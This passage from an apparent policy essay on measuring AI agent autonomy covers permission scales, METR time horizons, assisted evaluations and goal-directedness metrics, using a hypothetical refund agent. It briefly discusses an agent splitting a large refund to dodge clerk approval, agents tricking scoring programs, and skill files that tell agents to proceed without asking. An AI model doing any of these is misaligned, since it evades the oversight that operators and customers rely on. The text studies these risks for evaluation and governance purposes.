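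Some of the gap may come from how kappa corrects for chance agreement. Eight of the ten applications got the highest score for actions and two got the middle one. If the raters' individual scores were spread in the same way, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.30 would correspond to raw agreement of 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32, or about 78%. For orchestration, where the consensus scores split two, five and three, chance agreement would be 0.38 and raw agreement about 80%. So the raters may have disagreed about actions only slightly more often than about orchestration. The low kappa is still a problem for a regulator, because on such a lopsided sample it means that the raters did poorly at picking out the exceptions.

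Consensus can also mask inconsistent scoring. Cihon and colleagues describe two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in the same terms. Each has one sub-agent that involves a human, while the sub-agents that do the work run without one. The scoring rule puts mixed cases in the middle, but the consensus scores for human involvement were the highest possible for Dream Team and the lowest for GraphRAG. Perhaps the human was the main source of input in one and a fallback in the other, but the rule doesn't cover that distinction.

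Agreement seems to improve when the question is narrower. Stein (2026), one of the method's designers, later classified individual tools instead of whole applications. *How are AI agents used?* covers published descriptions of 177,436 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. A language model labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and human validators agreed with 81% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.7. Recognising that a tool called "send email" acts on the world is easier than working out everything an application might do.

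General-purpose tools weaken this approach. Stein also ranks tools by their power over payments, from 0 for none to 4 for direct control, such as sending cryptocurrency. The scoring instructions list a tool that runs commands and controls a computer's mouse and keyboard as an example of a 0, because payments are not its focus. An agent with that tool could still open a bank's website and make a transfer. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, so scoring powers from tool descriptions will probably miss more of those powers over time.

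### Approving clicks and approving large steps

Knowing that a program asks for approval is not enough to tell how autonomous it is. Cihon and colleagues compare an agent that tries several ways of finding information before asking a human with one that asks after every mouse click. They are unsure which is more autonomous, and suggest that the answer may depend on which kinds of action need approval.

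Counting approval requests makes the first agent look more autonomous, because it does more between requests. But if it only reads, it changes nothing outside itself in the meantime, and the human eventually gets a result they can judge. The second agent can do nothing without approval, but a request to click a particular button may reveal little about what will follow. If a refund took forty clicks, a clerk would probably soon stop reading the requests. Checking whether that happens requires records of use, but an inspector can see from the code what information the clerk gets with each request.

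A more useful question is how much the agent could do between approvals. The $200 limit in version 2 of the refund agent applies to each refund, so unless the code also caps the daily total, the agent could issue a thousand $200 refunds without asking anyone. An inspector can check for a daily cap in a few minutes, and whether there is one matters more than whether the human-input mode is "never" or "mixed".

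### Grading permissions and autonomy separately

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, give a deployment two grades, mainly to help designers in regulated settings such as public administration. The autonomy grade uses Feng and colleagues' five user roles. The other covers what the system can perceive and affect. Safin and Balta call this "agency" in the narrow sense, but most of it comes down to permissions:

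- At level 1 the model works only from material someone supplies.
- At level 2 it has safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
- At level 3 it can read outside sources but change nothing.
- At level 4 it can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
- At level 5 it can make changes that are costly to undo, such as final submissions and payments.

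Human approval affects only the autonomy grade and does not lower the permission level. A payment, for example, is hard to reverse whether or not a clerk approved it.

Safin and Balta illustrate the two scales, autonomy and permissions, with four configurations. The "baseline" is low on both. For example, a person pastes in a document, the agent summarises it, and the person copies the summary elsewhere. A "supertool" has extensive permissions but little autonomy, like an agent that updates official records only when an operator triggers each step. An "autonomous monitor" has high autonomy but limited permissions, like an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. A "transformative agent" is high on both, and might run an entire procurement process while a human watches. A scale of autonomy alone would put the monitor and the procurement agent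 at about the same level, even though only the procurement agent can sign a contract.

Safin and Balta mainly argue that the two grades constrain each other. With more autonomy, humans have fewer chances to catch errors, so the agent needs narrower permissions to be reliable. This is plausible, but they sketched their curves of equally workable combinations without data. They also describe the transformative corner as a theoretical target that is hard to reach, yet version 3 of the refund agent is already there because the shop deleted a spending limit. The permission scale depends on how hard an action is to undo, not on how much is at stake, so a $15 refund and a procurement contract both count as level 5.

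Reversibility can itself be hard to judge. In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, an agent sorts incoming documents for a public body and emails each one to the responsible unit. They put the emails at level 4, as reversible, and note that recipients can catch mistakes. That works less well for a misdirected medical record than for an invoice, because catching the mistake doesn't restore the patient's privacy once someone has read the record.

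Safin and Balta also list six design tactics, some of which give an inspector specific things to look for. "Write staging" puts a draft between the agent and the official record, as version 1 does. "Tool fencing" builds a limit into the tool, which rejects any call outside it. The $200 limit in version 2 is a fence if the payment tool enforces it. If the limit is only a sentence in the model's instructions, it holds only if the model follows it, so an inspector should give it less credit.

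### Scoring the refund agent

For the scores below, we assume that the shop built the agent with AutoGen, gave it a fixed set of tools, switched off code execution and ran it in a container with a browser configured. We also assume a limit of several rounds, a log, and a payment tool that uses an outside payment company.

| Scale | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cihon and colleagues: actions, environment, orchestration, observability | Middle on all four | Middle on all four | Middle on all four |
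| Cihon and colleagues: human in the loop | Lower or higher | Middle | Higher |
| Stein: power over payments (0 to 4) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Safin and Balta: permissions | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Safin and Balta: autonomy | 4 | 5 up to $200, 4 above | 5 |

Version 1's score for human involvement depends on which software the clerk uses. If the clerk answers the agent inside AutoGen, the human-input mode is "always" and the score is lower. But the shop could instead have the agent save drafts to a queue, which the clerk opens later in the payment system. The agent would then never ask for human input, so an inspector who read only its code would miss the clerk and give version 1 the same score as version 3. Version 1 would even look more autonomous than version 2, which sometimes asks for input.

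The permission scales avoid this mistake because they grade what the agent's tools can do. Version 1 scores below the other two on both scales because it can only prepare a refund. Versions 2 and 3 score the same on each scale because both can make payments, but Safin and Balta's two grades together distinguish all three.

### How much developers disclose

Scoring a system this way requires access to its code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) shows that outsiders rarely have it. The index documents 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio, in 45 fields each, using public information and correspondence with developers but no experiments.

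Of the 30 products, 23 are fully closed source. The other seven publish their agent framework or the software around the model, which is the part Cihon's method scores. Public documents describe sandboxing or similar isolation for only nine products. Ten provide detailed traces of the agent's actions, and another six show summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, most often those on safety and on how agents interact with other people and websites. An empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, because a developer may have one and not describe it.

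Approval rules vary by type of product. Several coding agents require approval before editing files or running commands, whereas some browser agents require it only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Staufer and colleagues also graded each product on Feng's ladder, but many of the grades are ranges. Claude Code's grade ranges from level 1 to level 4, depending on whether the user has turned on automatic approval. Such a range shows a buyer what the product allows, but an inspector needs to know which mode a particular company uses.

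When a business builds an agent on another company's platform, the information needed to score it may be split among several parties. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets customers build agents from templates. These agents need approval for their actions by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. If the shop had built its refund agent this way, a regulator would have to question both companies.

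### What static inspection cannot see

Even complete source code may not contain the permission rules in force. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that one of them, OpenCode, combines rules from several layers: its own defaults, the built-in agent, the user's configuration, the individual agent and the current session. The last matching rule applies. An inspector who reads the published code can see that OpenCode allows most actions inside a project by default, but not what a user has changed.

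Some rules are written in plain language instead of code. Many agents load "skills", which are reusable instruction files, when a task calls for them. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, estimate that about one in seventeen of 1.53 million English-language skills contains an instruction that loosens human oversight, such as one to proceed without asking. A rater who checks only the settings would give an agent the same score before and after it loaded such a file.

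Simple searches also miss things that a careful reader would find. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a study of agents that work in repeated cycles, first searched 256 software projects for telltale file patterns and found no goals, budgets or verifiers (components that check an agent's work). When Claude Code read the same projects, it recorded goals in 55, budgets in 101 and verifiers in 76. Cihon and colleagues hope to use AI graders to score far more applications. This result suggests that such graders would notice more than a search for settings, but it does not show that they would be right, so someone would still have to check a sample by hand.

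A system's code doesn't show how often a rule takes effect. The document-sorting agent in Safin and Balta's example originally needed an expert's approval for every email. As its accuracy improved, the designers dropped this step and had the agent consult an expert only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Reading the code would reveal the threshold but not the share of documents that require an expert. If that share were 40%, the experts would still do much of the sorting, while at 0.1% they would hardly be involved.

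An inspector also cannot tell from the code how the model will use the freedom it has. If version 2's limit applies to each payment but not to each order, the code shows that the agent could split a $600 claim into smaller payments to avoid asking the clerk. Someone has to give the agent a $600 claim to find out whether it does.

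## Scoring a system from controlled tests

A tester can give version 2 of the refund agent the same $600 claim fifty times and count how often it splits the payment to avoid the clerk. This measures one behavior of one agent, but a regulator can't design a new experiment for every product. In a standard test, many agents attempt the same tasks and the testers turn the results into a score. The best-known score is the time horizon, published by the nonprofit METR. It describes how difficult a task an agent can finish. Feng and colleagues have proposed the assisted evaluation, which grades an agent by how much help it needs.

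### From human working times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests that mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR first hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times on each task. An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. Staff check suspicious runs for cases where the agent tricked the scoring program.

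The next step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the probability that an agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, which is easier to use. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

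Suppose an agent has an h of two hours and a β of 1. On a 30-minute task its odds are 4 to 1, so it succeeds 80% of the time. On an eight-hour task its odds are 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of success. A second agent with the same h but a β of 0.5 has an 80% horizon of only seven and a half minutes. Both agents have an h of two hours, but a business that needs reliable work would much prefer the first.

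### The 2026 estimates

In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model was close to finishing everything in the test, which makes it hard to tell one strong model from another. If a law had put extra duties on models with a horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether it applied to Opus 4.6. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

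METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

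The trend in time horizons is better established than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. This is a problem for governance because a legal threshold applies to the level a particular model has reached, not to the rate of progress across models.

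### Objections to the time horizon

One objection is that the tasks are narrow. METR agrees that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do every two-hour intellectual job. In follow-up work, it found that horizons in other fields showed similar exponential growth but at different absolute levels, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore weak evidence about how well a model handles refunds.

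The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR acknowledges this too, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when scoring was holistic instead of automatic. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

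Some evidence from workplaces supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data on real work inside AI companies. He finds that, at 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. However, he derived the METR-style horizons by converting scores from a different capability index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Even a much smaller gap would be a good reason not to read a horizon as a forecast of performance on the job.

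There were also too few long tasks, at least before November. The earlier set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. About 15% of the tasks are public. When METR excluded the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks at which the model excelled. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

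The choice of curve also affects the score. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which stretched it further into the long tasks. Without them, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A regulator who used only the 50% figure would have recorded a more reliable model as a less capable one. METR notes that most reasonable alternatives to its statistical model still give results inside its confidence intervals, but this is partly because the intervals are so wide.

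Measuring tasks in hours of human time may not avoid the problems of ordinal scales, because equal differences in time need not be equal differences in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and compared this with the human times. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also report that 29% of the tasks had no usable human times, so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those.

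*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that tasks of the same length also differ greatly in difficulty. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer whose work resembles the tasks with mixed results would get roughly the performance the horizon suggests, but most buyers would get much better or much worse.

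### Human time and running time

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person. METR explicitly rejects the reading, which is common, that the agent can work alone for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in a few hours.

An agent with a short horizon can run for a long time. METR explains that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because someone could split the work among many people. By the same reasoning, if a clerk takes five minutes to process a refund, an agent that processes refunds all weekend is doing five-minute tasks. Measuring how long agents work between interruptions requires usage records.

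The horizon also leaves out what a system is permitted to do, because it measures capability. METR picks the surrounding software that gets the best results from a model on a small practice set, then lets the model work up to a fixed limit on time and text. The resulting measure is useful for some purposes, such as safety frameworks concerned with what a model could do if allowed. Feng and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use a model's ability to complete certain multi-step tasks alone as a risk threshold in their frameworks. The horizon is much less useful for deciding how to supervise a deployment.

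All three versions of the refund agent would get the same time horizon, as in any test of the model alone, because they differ only in what happens after the agent has worked out the refund. Building a special set of refund tasks and timing clerks on them would not change this, but it would help the shop estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. If the agent had a two-hour horizon on refunds and a β of 1, its odds of getting a five-minute refund right would be 24 to 1, or 96%. At 400 refunds a day, that is 16 mistakes. In version 1 the clerk could catch all 16 before they take effect, whereas in version 3 the manager discovers them the next day. The true number could be higher, because METR finds that models sometimes fail very easy tasks that the curve predicts they will pass.

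### Adding help until the agent passes

The assisted evaluation brings the user into the test. Feng and colleagues want it partly because inspecting code reveals little about how an agent and its user interact. A standby user, who can be a person or another AI, is available throughout and keeps a log of any help given. The testers choose a threshold T for success and proceed in rounds:

1. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches T, it is at Level 5, where the user only observes.
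2. If it falls short, the user starts approving and rejecting its proposals, as at Level 4. If that isn't enough, the user also gives advice and preferences, as at Level 3, and so on down the ladder.
3. Once the agent reaches T, the testers read the log and assign the level that matches the help it received.

An agent that ends up at Level 1 has to go through five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the testers expect and moving up or down from there.

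The value of T is left open, and the result can depend heavily on it. Suppose a research agent passes 62% of its tasks alone, 74% with approvals, 88% with advice as well, and 95% when the user shares the work.

| Threshold T | Help needed to reach it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 5 |
| 70% | Approvals | 4 |
| 80% | Advice | 3 |
| 90% | Shared work | 2 |

The agent is the same in every row. If higher levels brought stricter rules, its developer would have an incentive to argue for a demanding threshold, which would sound rigorous but lower the agent's grade. Choosing harder tasks would have the same effect.

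It also matters whether T applies to the average or to each task. Feng and colleagues write that a Level 5 agent must reach T on "all main tasks". An agent that succeeds in 95% of its attempts at each of four tasks and 60% at a fifth averages 88%. With T at 80%, it would be at Level 5 based on its average, but the fifth task would put it at least one level lower if T applied to each task.

The quality of the help also affects the result. An expert standby user might rescue an agent with one comment where an ordinary customer would have to take over. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and others hesitated to instruct it because they didn't know how far it would go. Testers who brief their standby users well will avoid this confusion, but may then assign a level that depends on better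 help than real users will provide.

### Help needed and help sought

The assisted evaluation fits poorly with Feng and colleagues' view of autonomy as a design choice. They write that an evaluation should measure the involvement "requested by an agent", but in the next paragraph they describe a test that finds the minimum involvement the agent needs. That test would better fit Lassiter and Bent's definition, which treats autonomy as a "capacity to operate without external guidance".

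The difference matters most for an agent that needs help and doesn't ask for it, such as a version 3 with a poor model. A version 1 with an excellent model does the opposite, submitting every refund for approval although it rarely needs help. This is wasteful but gives a regulator little reason to worry.

The test is better suited to deciding how much autonomy an agent should be allowed. Feng and colleagues' proposed certificates would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate, and good performance without help supports a higher maximum. But they also want developers to prove that an agent operates at its certified level and no higher, which requires testers to observe when it asks for help. Version 3, which performs poorly, might then be certified for a maximum of Level 3 but actually operate at Level 5. A regulator would learn more from the gap between those two levels than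 from either alone.

Measuring the help an agent seeks would require a slightly different experiment. The testers would leave the agent as the company runs it, and the standby user would respond only when the agent asked. The testers would also have to decide in advance which cases the agent should ask about, because the number of requests doesn't show whether it asked about the right ones. Suppose 20 of 100 complaints should go to a person, and two agents each ask about 20. If one asks about 15 of the right cases and the other about 5, the first decides 5 cases alone that it should have asked about, and the second decides 15.

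Part of this behaviour now comes from the model. Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as filling in routine details itself, asking only about gaps that would change the direction of the work, and waiting for the user at key decisions. If it does this well, an operator could give it more freedom without losing control of the important choices. Switching models could also change how often a shop's agent asks for help. A spending limit enforced in code would still apply after the switch, but a general instruction to "ask when unsure" might work quite differently.

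METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the human work needed to reach a fixed standard, which is close to what an assisted evaluation does. In the pilot, researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Hours of human work are a finer measure than five levels, so a small change in the target would probably shift the result slightly rather than move an agent a whole level. However, the pilot used only one task, and total hours don't show whether the model asked for help or a person stepped in unasked.

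### The refund agent in an assisted evaluation

Suppose a tester gives each version of the refund agent 1,000 complaints that all deserve a refund, 100 of them for more than $200. The model calculates the right refund in 96% of cases, whatever the amount. A clerk who reviews a wrong draft notices the error half the time, and the agent then corrects it. A case counts as a success if the customer receives the right refund, and T applies to the total.

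Version 1 can't issue refunds, so it scores zero without a clerk and 98% with one. Version 2 scores 86.4% alone, because the 100 larger refunds remain pending, and 96.2% with a clerk. Version 3 scores 96% alone and has no way to involve a clerk.

| Threshold T | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5 |
| 90% | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| 97% | Level 4 | Fails as built | Fails as built |

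With a threshold of 80%, version 2 gets the same level as version 3, because it can leave every large refund unpaid and still pass. With a threshold of 90%, it gets the same level as version 1. The levels also depend on what counts as success. If the tester accepted a correct draft, all three versions would score 96% working alone, and version 1 would be at Level 5 for either of the lower thresholds, even though it can't pay refunds.

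At 97%, the procedure calls for more user involvement in versions 2 and 3. Version 2 shows the clerk only the large refunds, and version 3 shows the clerk nothing. The tester would have to add a way for a person to review the payments the clerk doesn't see, and would then be grading a different agent from the one the shop runs.

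## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Time horizons and assisted evaluations measure only whether an agent succeeds, but an agent can pursue a goal relentlessly and still fail, or achieve one by accident. Most attempts to measure goal-directedness itself start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance".

For Dennett, a system counts as an agent to the extent that we can predict it well by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and acted rationally on them. He calls this taking the intentional stance. Taking the physical stance means predicting a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than the idea that it wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline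 case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's Go-playing network would be a vast list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues instead that if people can't explain a system well without calling it an agent, that is good evidence that it is one. Regulators mostly don't need to settle this dispute, because the supervision a refund agent needs depends on what it will do.

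### Two formal versions of the stance

Orseau and colleagues formalised the stance by calculating the relative probability of two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" reacts to what is in front of it according to a fixed table, while an "agent" pursues a goal with occasional errors. The method starts with equal odds for the two explanations and updates them by how well each one predicts the recorded moves. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was more than 900 times as probable as the device explanation. The agent explanation was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle turned at every wall, the device explanation was more probable, although an observer might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

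Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a record of behaviour can make an accidental effect look intended. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not be bigger if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If an experimenter moves the cheese from the right of a mouse's box to the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. A thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. An inspector could test the refund agent this way by changing the payment tool to send vouchers, saying so in the tool's description, and checking whether the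 agent still uses it for customers who are owed money.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a hypothesised goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation starts with a goal, written as a utility function U that gives each outcome a value. For every level of success at that goal, the method builds a model that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The set of models therefore covers clumsy pursuers of the goal as well as skilful ones, without assuming anything else about them. The method then finds the model that best predicts the system's actual choices, and compares its accuracy with that of a uniform guess:

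MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ_D ( log₂ m(D | I_D) − log₂ (1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, E_π is the average over that behaviour, and m is one of the models. The sum runs over the decisions D. I_D is the information available at a decision, and n_D is the number of options. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the result in bits.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 0.8. The model's average log-probability is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72. A uniform guess gives each move a probability of 0.5, so its average log-probability is −1. The difference is 0.28 bits.

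| Moves toward the cheese | Best model's average log-probability | Uniform guess | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −1 | 0 bits |
| 80% | −0.72 | −1 | 0.28 bits |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | 1 bit |

A mouse that moves toward the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.28, and one that always runs away from it scores a full bit. Consistent avoidance scores high because MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance would distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it.

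Suppose half of all complaints deserve a refund and the refund agent approves or refuses correctly 96% of the time. It then scores about 0.76 bits per decision relative to the goal of paying customers what they are owed. All three versions get roughly this score. A clerk who catches some errors makes each draft matter less, but MEG does not change when every value in the utility function shrinks by the same factor. The score would drop to zero only if the clerk ignored all the drafts, because a system cannot be goal-directed toward something it cannot influence.

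### What the score depends on

The score depends on which goal the inspector chooses to test. If version 2 splits large refunds to avoid the clerk, it still pays customers what they are owed, so its score for the goal of paying them correctly stays the same. The splitting would show up only if someone tested the goal of avoiding the clerk. The method can also search a class of goals for the one that fits best, but the class needs limits. If it includes goals about the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces.

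A thermostat that always switches the heating on or off correctly scores a full bit per decision, the same as the perfect mouse, although Kenton and colleagues would not call it an agent. The bits also add up over time. A thermostat that makes one decision a minute could score 1,440 bits in a day, while a chess program that found the single best of 30 moves 40 times in a row would score about 196. A regulator who treated these totals as amounts of agency would supervise the thermostat more closely than the chess program. MEG is best read as the amount of evidence that a system pursues a goal, and a simple system can provide a lot of evidence.

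Easy goals produce low scores even when a system pursues them perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues showed this in a simulated world of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the score of a perfect agent fell, because more behaviors would have succeeded. When they let the method search for a goal, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if its goal were to reach only those. The search had found this narrower goal rather than the one the agent was built to pursue.

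Computing MEG also requires running alternative policies in the system's environment, so an inspector can't do it from logs alone. For the refund agent, this would mean building a simulated shop with simulated customers. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be infeasible for large problems, and that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different situations.

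Measurement would be even harder if customers learned which complaints get paid. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that methods like MEG treat the system as the only decision-maker. If two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to work this out grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs toward cheese might be after any cheese, that particular piece or simply food, and its behaviour in one maze isn't enough to tell which.

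Empowerment, the measure of influence that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest for efficacy, can be estimated without naming a goal. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed a way to estimate it from an agent's text interactions in games and on websites, and found that it correlates strongly with average task performance. This correlation makes empowerment an easy substitute for a benchmark, but also suggests that it would add little to the capability tests regulators already have.

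### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

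where R_actual is the system's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_capable is the result it would get if it used its abilities fully. If random choices build a 15 cm tower on average, the model could manage 17 cm, and it actually builds 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75. A weak model can therefore score 1 by doing its limited best.

They estimated R_capable by testing parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a simulated set of up to five. It could measure the blocks, but each measurement was off by about 10%, so a careful model would measure several times. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors in 10,000 simulations to estimate how tall its towers would have been if it had measured as carefully when building them. Other tasks involved dividing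 blocks into two towers of similar height. In some of these, the model had to move the blocks itself, while the simulation sometimes altered its moves or interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times at each number of blocks. Most models did not use their abilities fully, especially when a task involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but started building instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

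The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. This ranking differed from their ranking by ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building an arrangement that someone else had specified, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what it could have achieved.

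The method assumes models make a full effort on the small tests. If a model is careless there too, the method will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that measures once may be following another goal from its training, such as finishing quickly. The models were all released by early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the simulation's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

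The same design would work for the refund agent. Suppose the agent is right in 98% of cases when asked only whether an order already has a refund, but in 80% when it handles whole complaints, because it sometimes skips the check. Guessing would be right half the time, so the score is (80 − 50) / (98 − 50), or about 0.63. All three versions would get the same score. Everitt and colleagues worry mainly about excessive goal-directedness, which can lead a system to use unethical or unsafe means. Here the problem is too little goal-directedness, and the shop could solve it by requiring the check in code.

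A follow-up by other researchers looked at goals that nobody had set. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids and compared its moves with the best possible ones. Its accuracy fell as the grids gained size and walls, but did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored a grid. They then added a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A test that scored only progress toward the exit would have counted these moves as errors without showing that they led toward the key.

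### Whether agency depends on the observer

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a "reference frame", a set of commitments that the system itself does not determine. The paper starts from a definition of agency with four conditions and argues that each one depends on such a choice.

- An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. Observers can usually draw this boundary in several plausible places. For a person using a stick, they might include the stick or leave it out.
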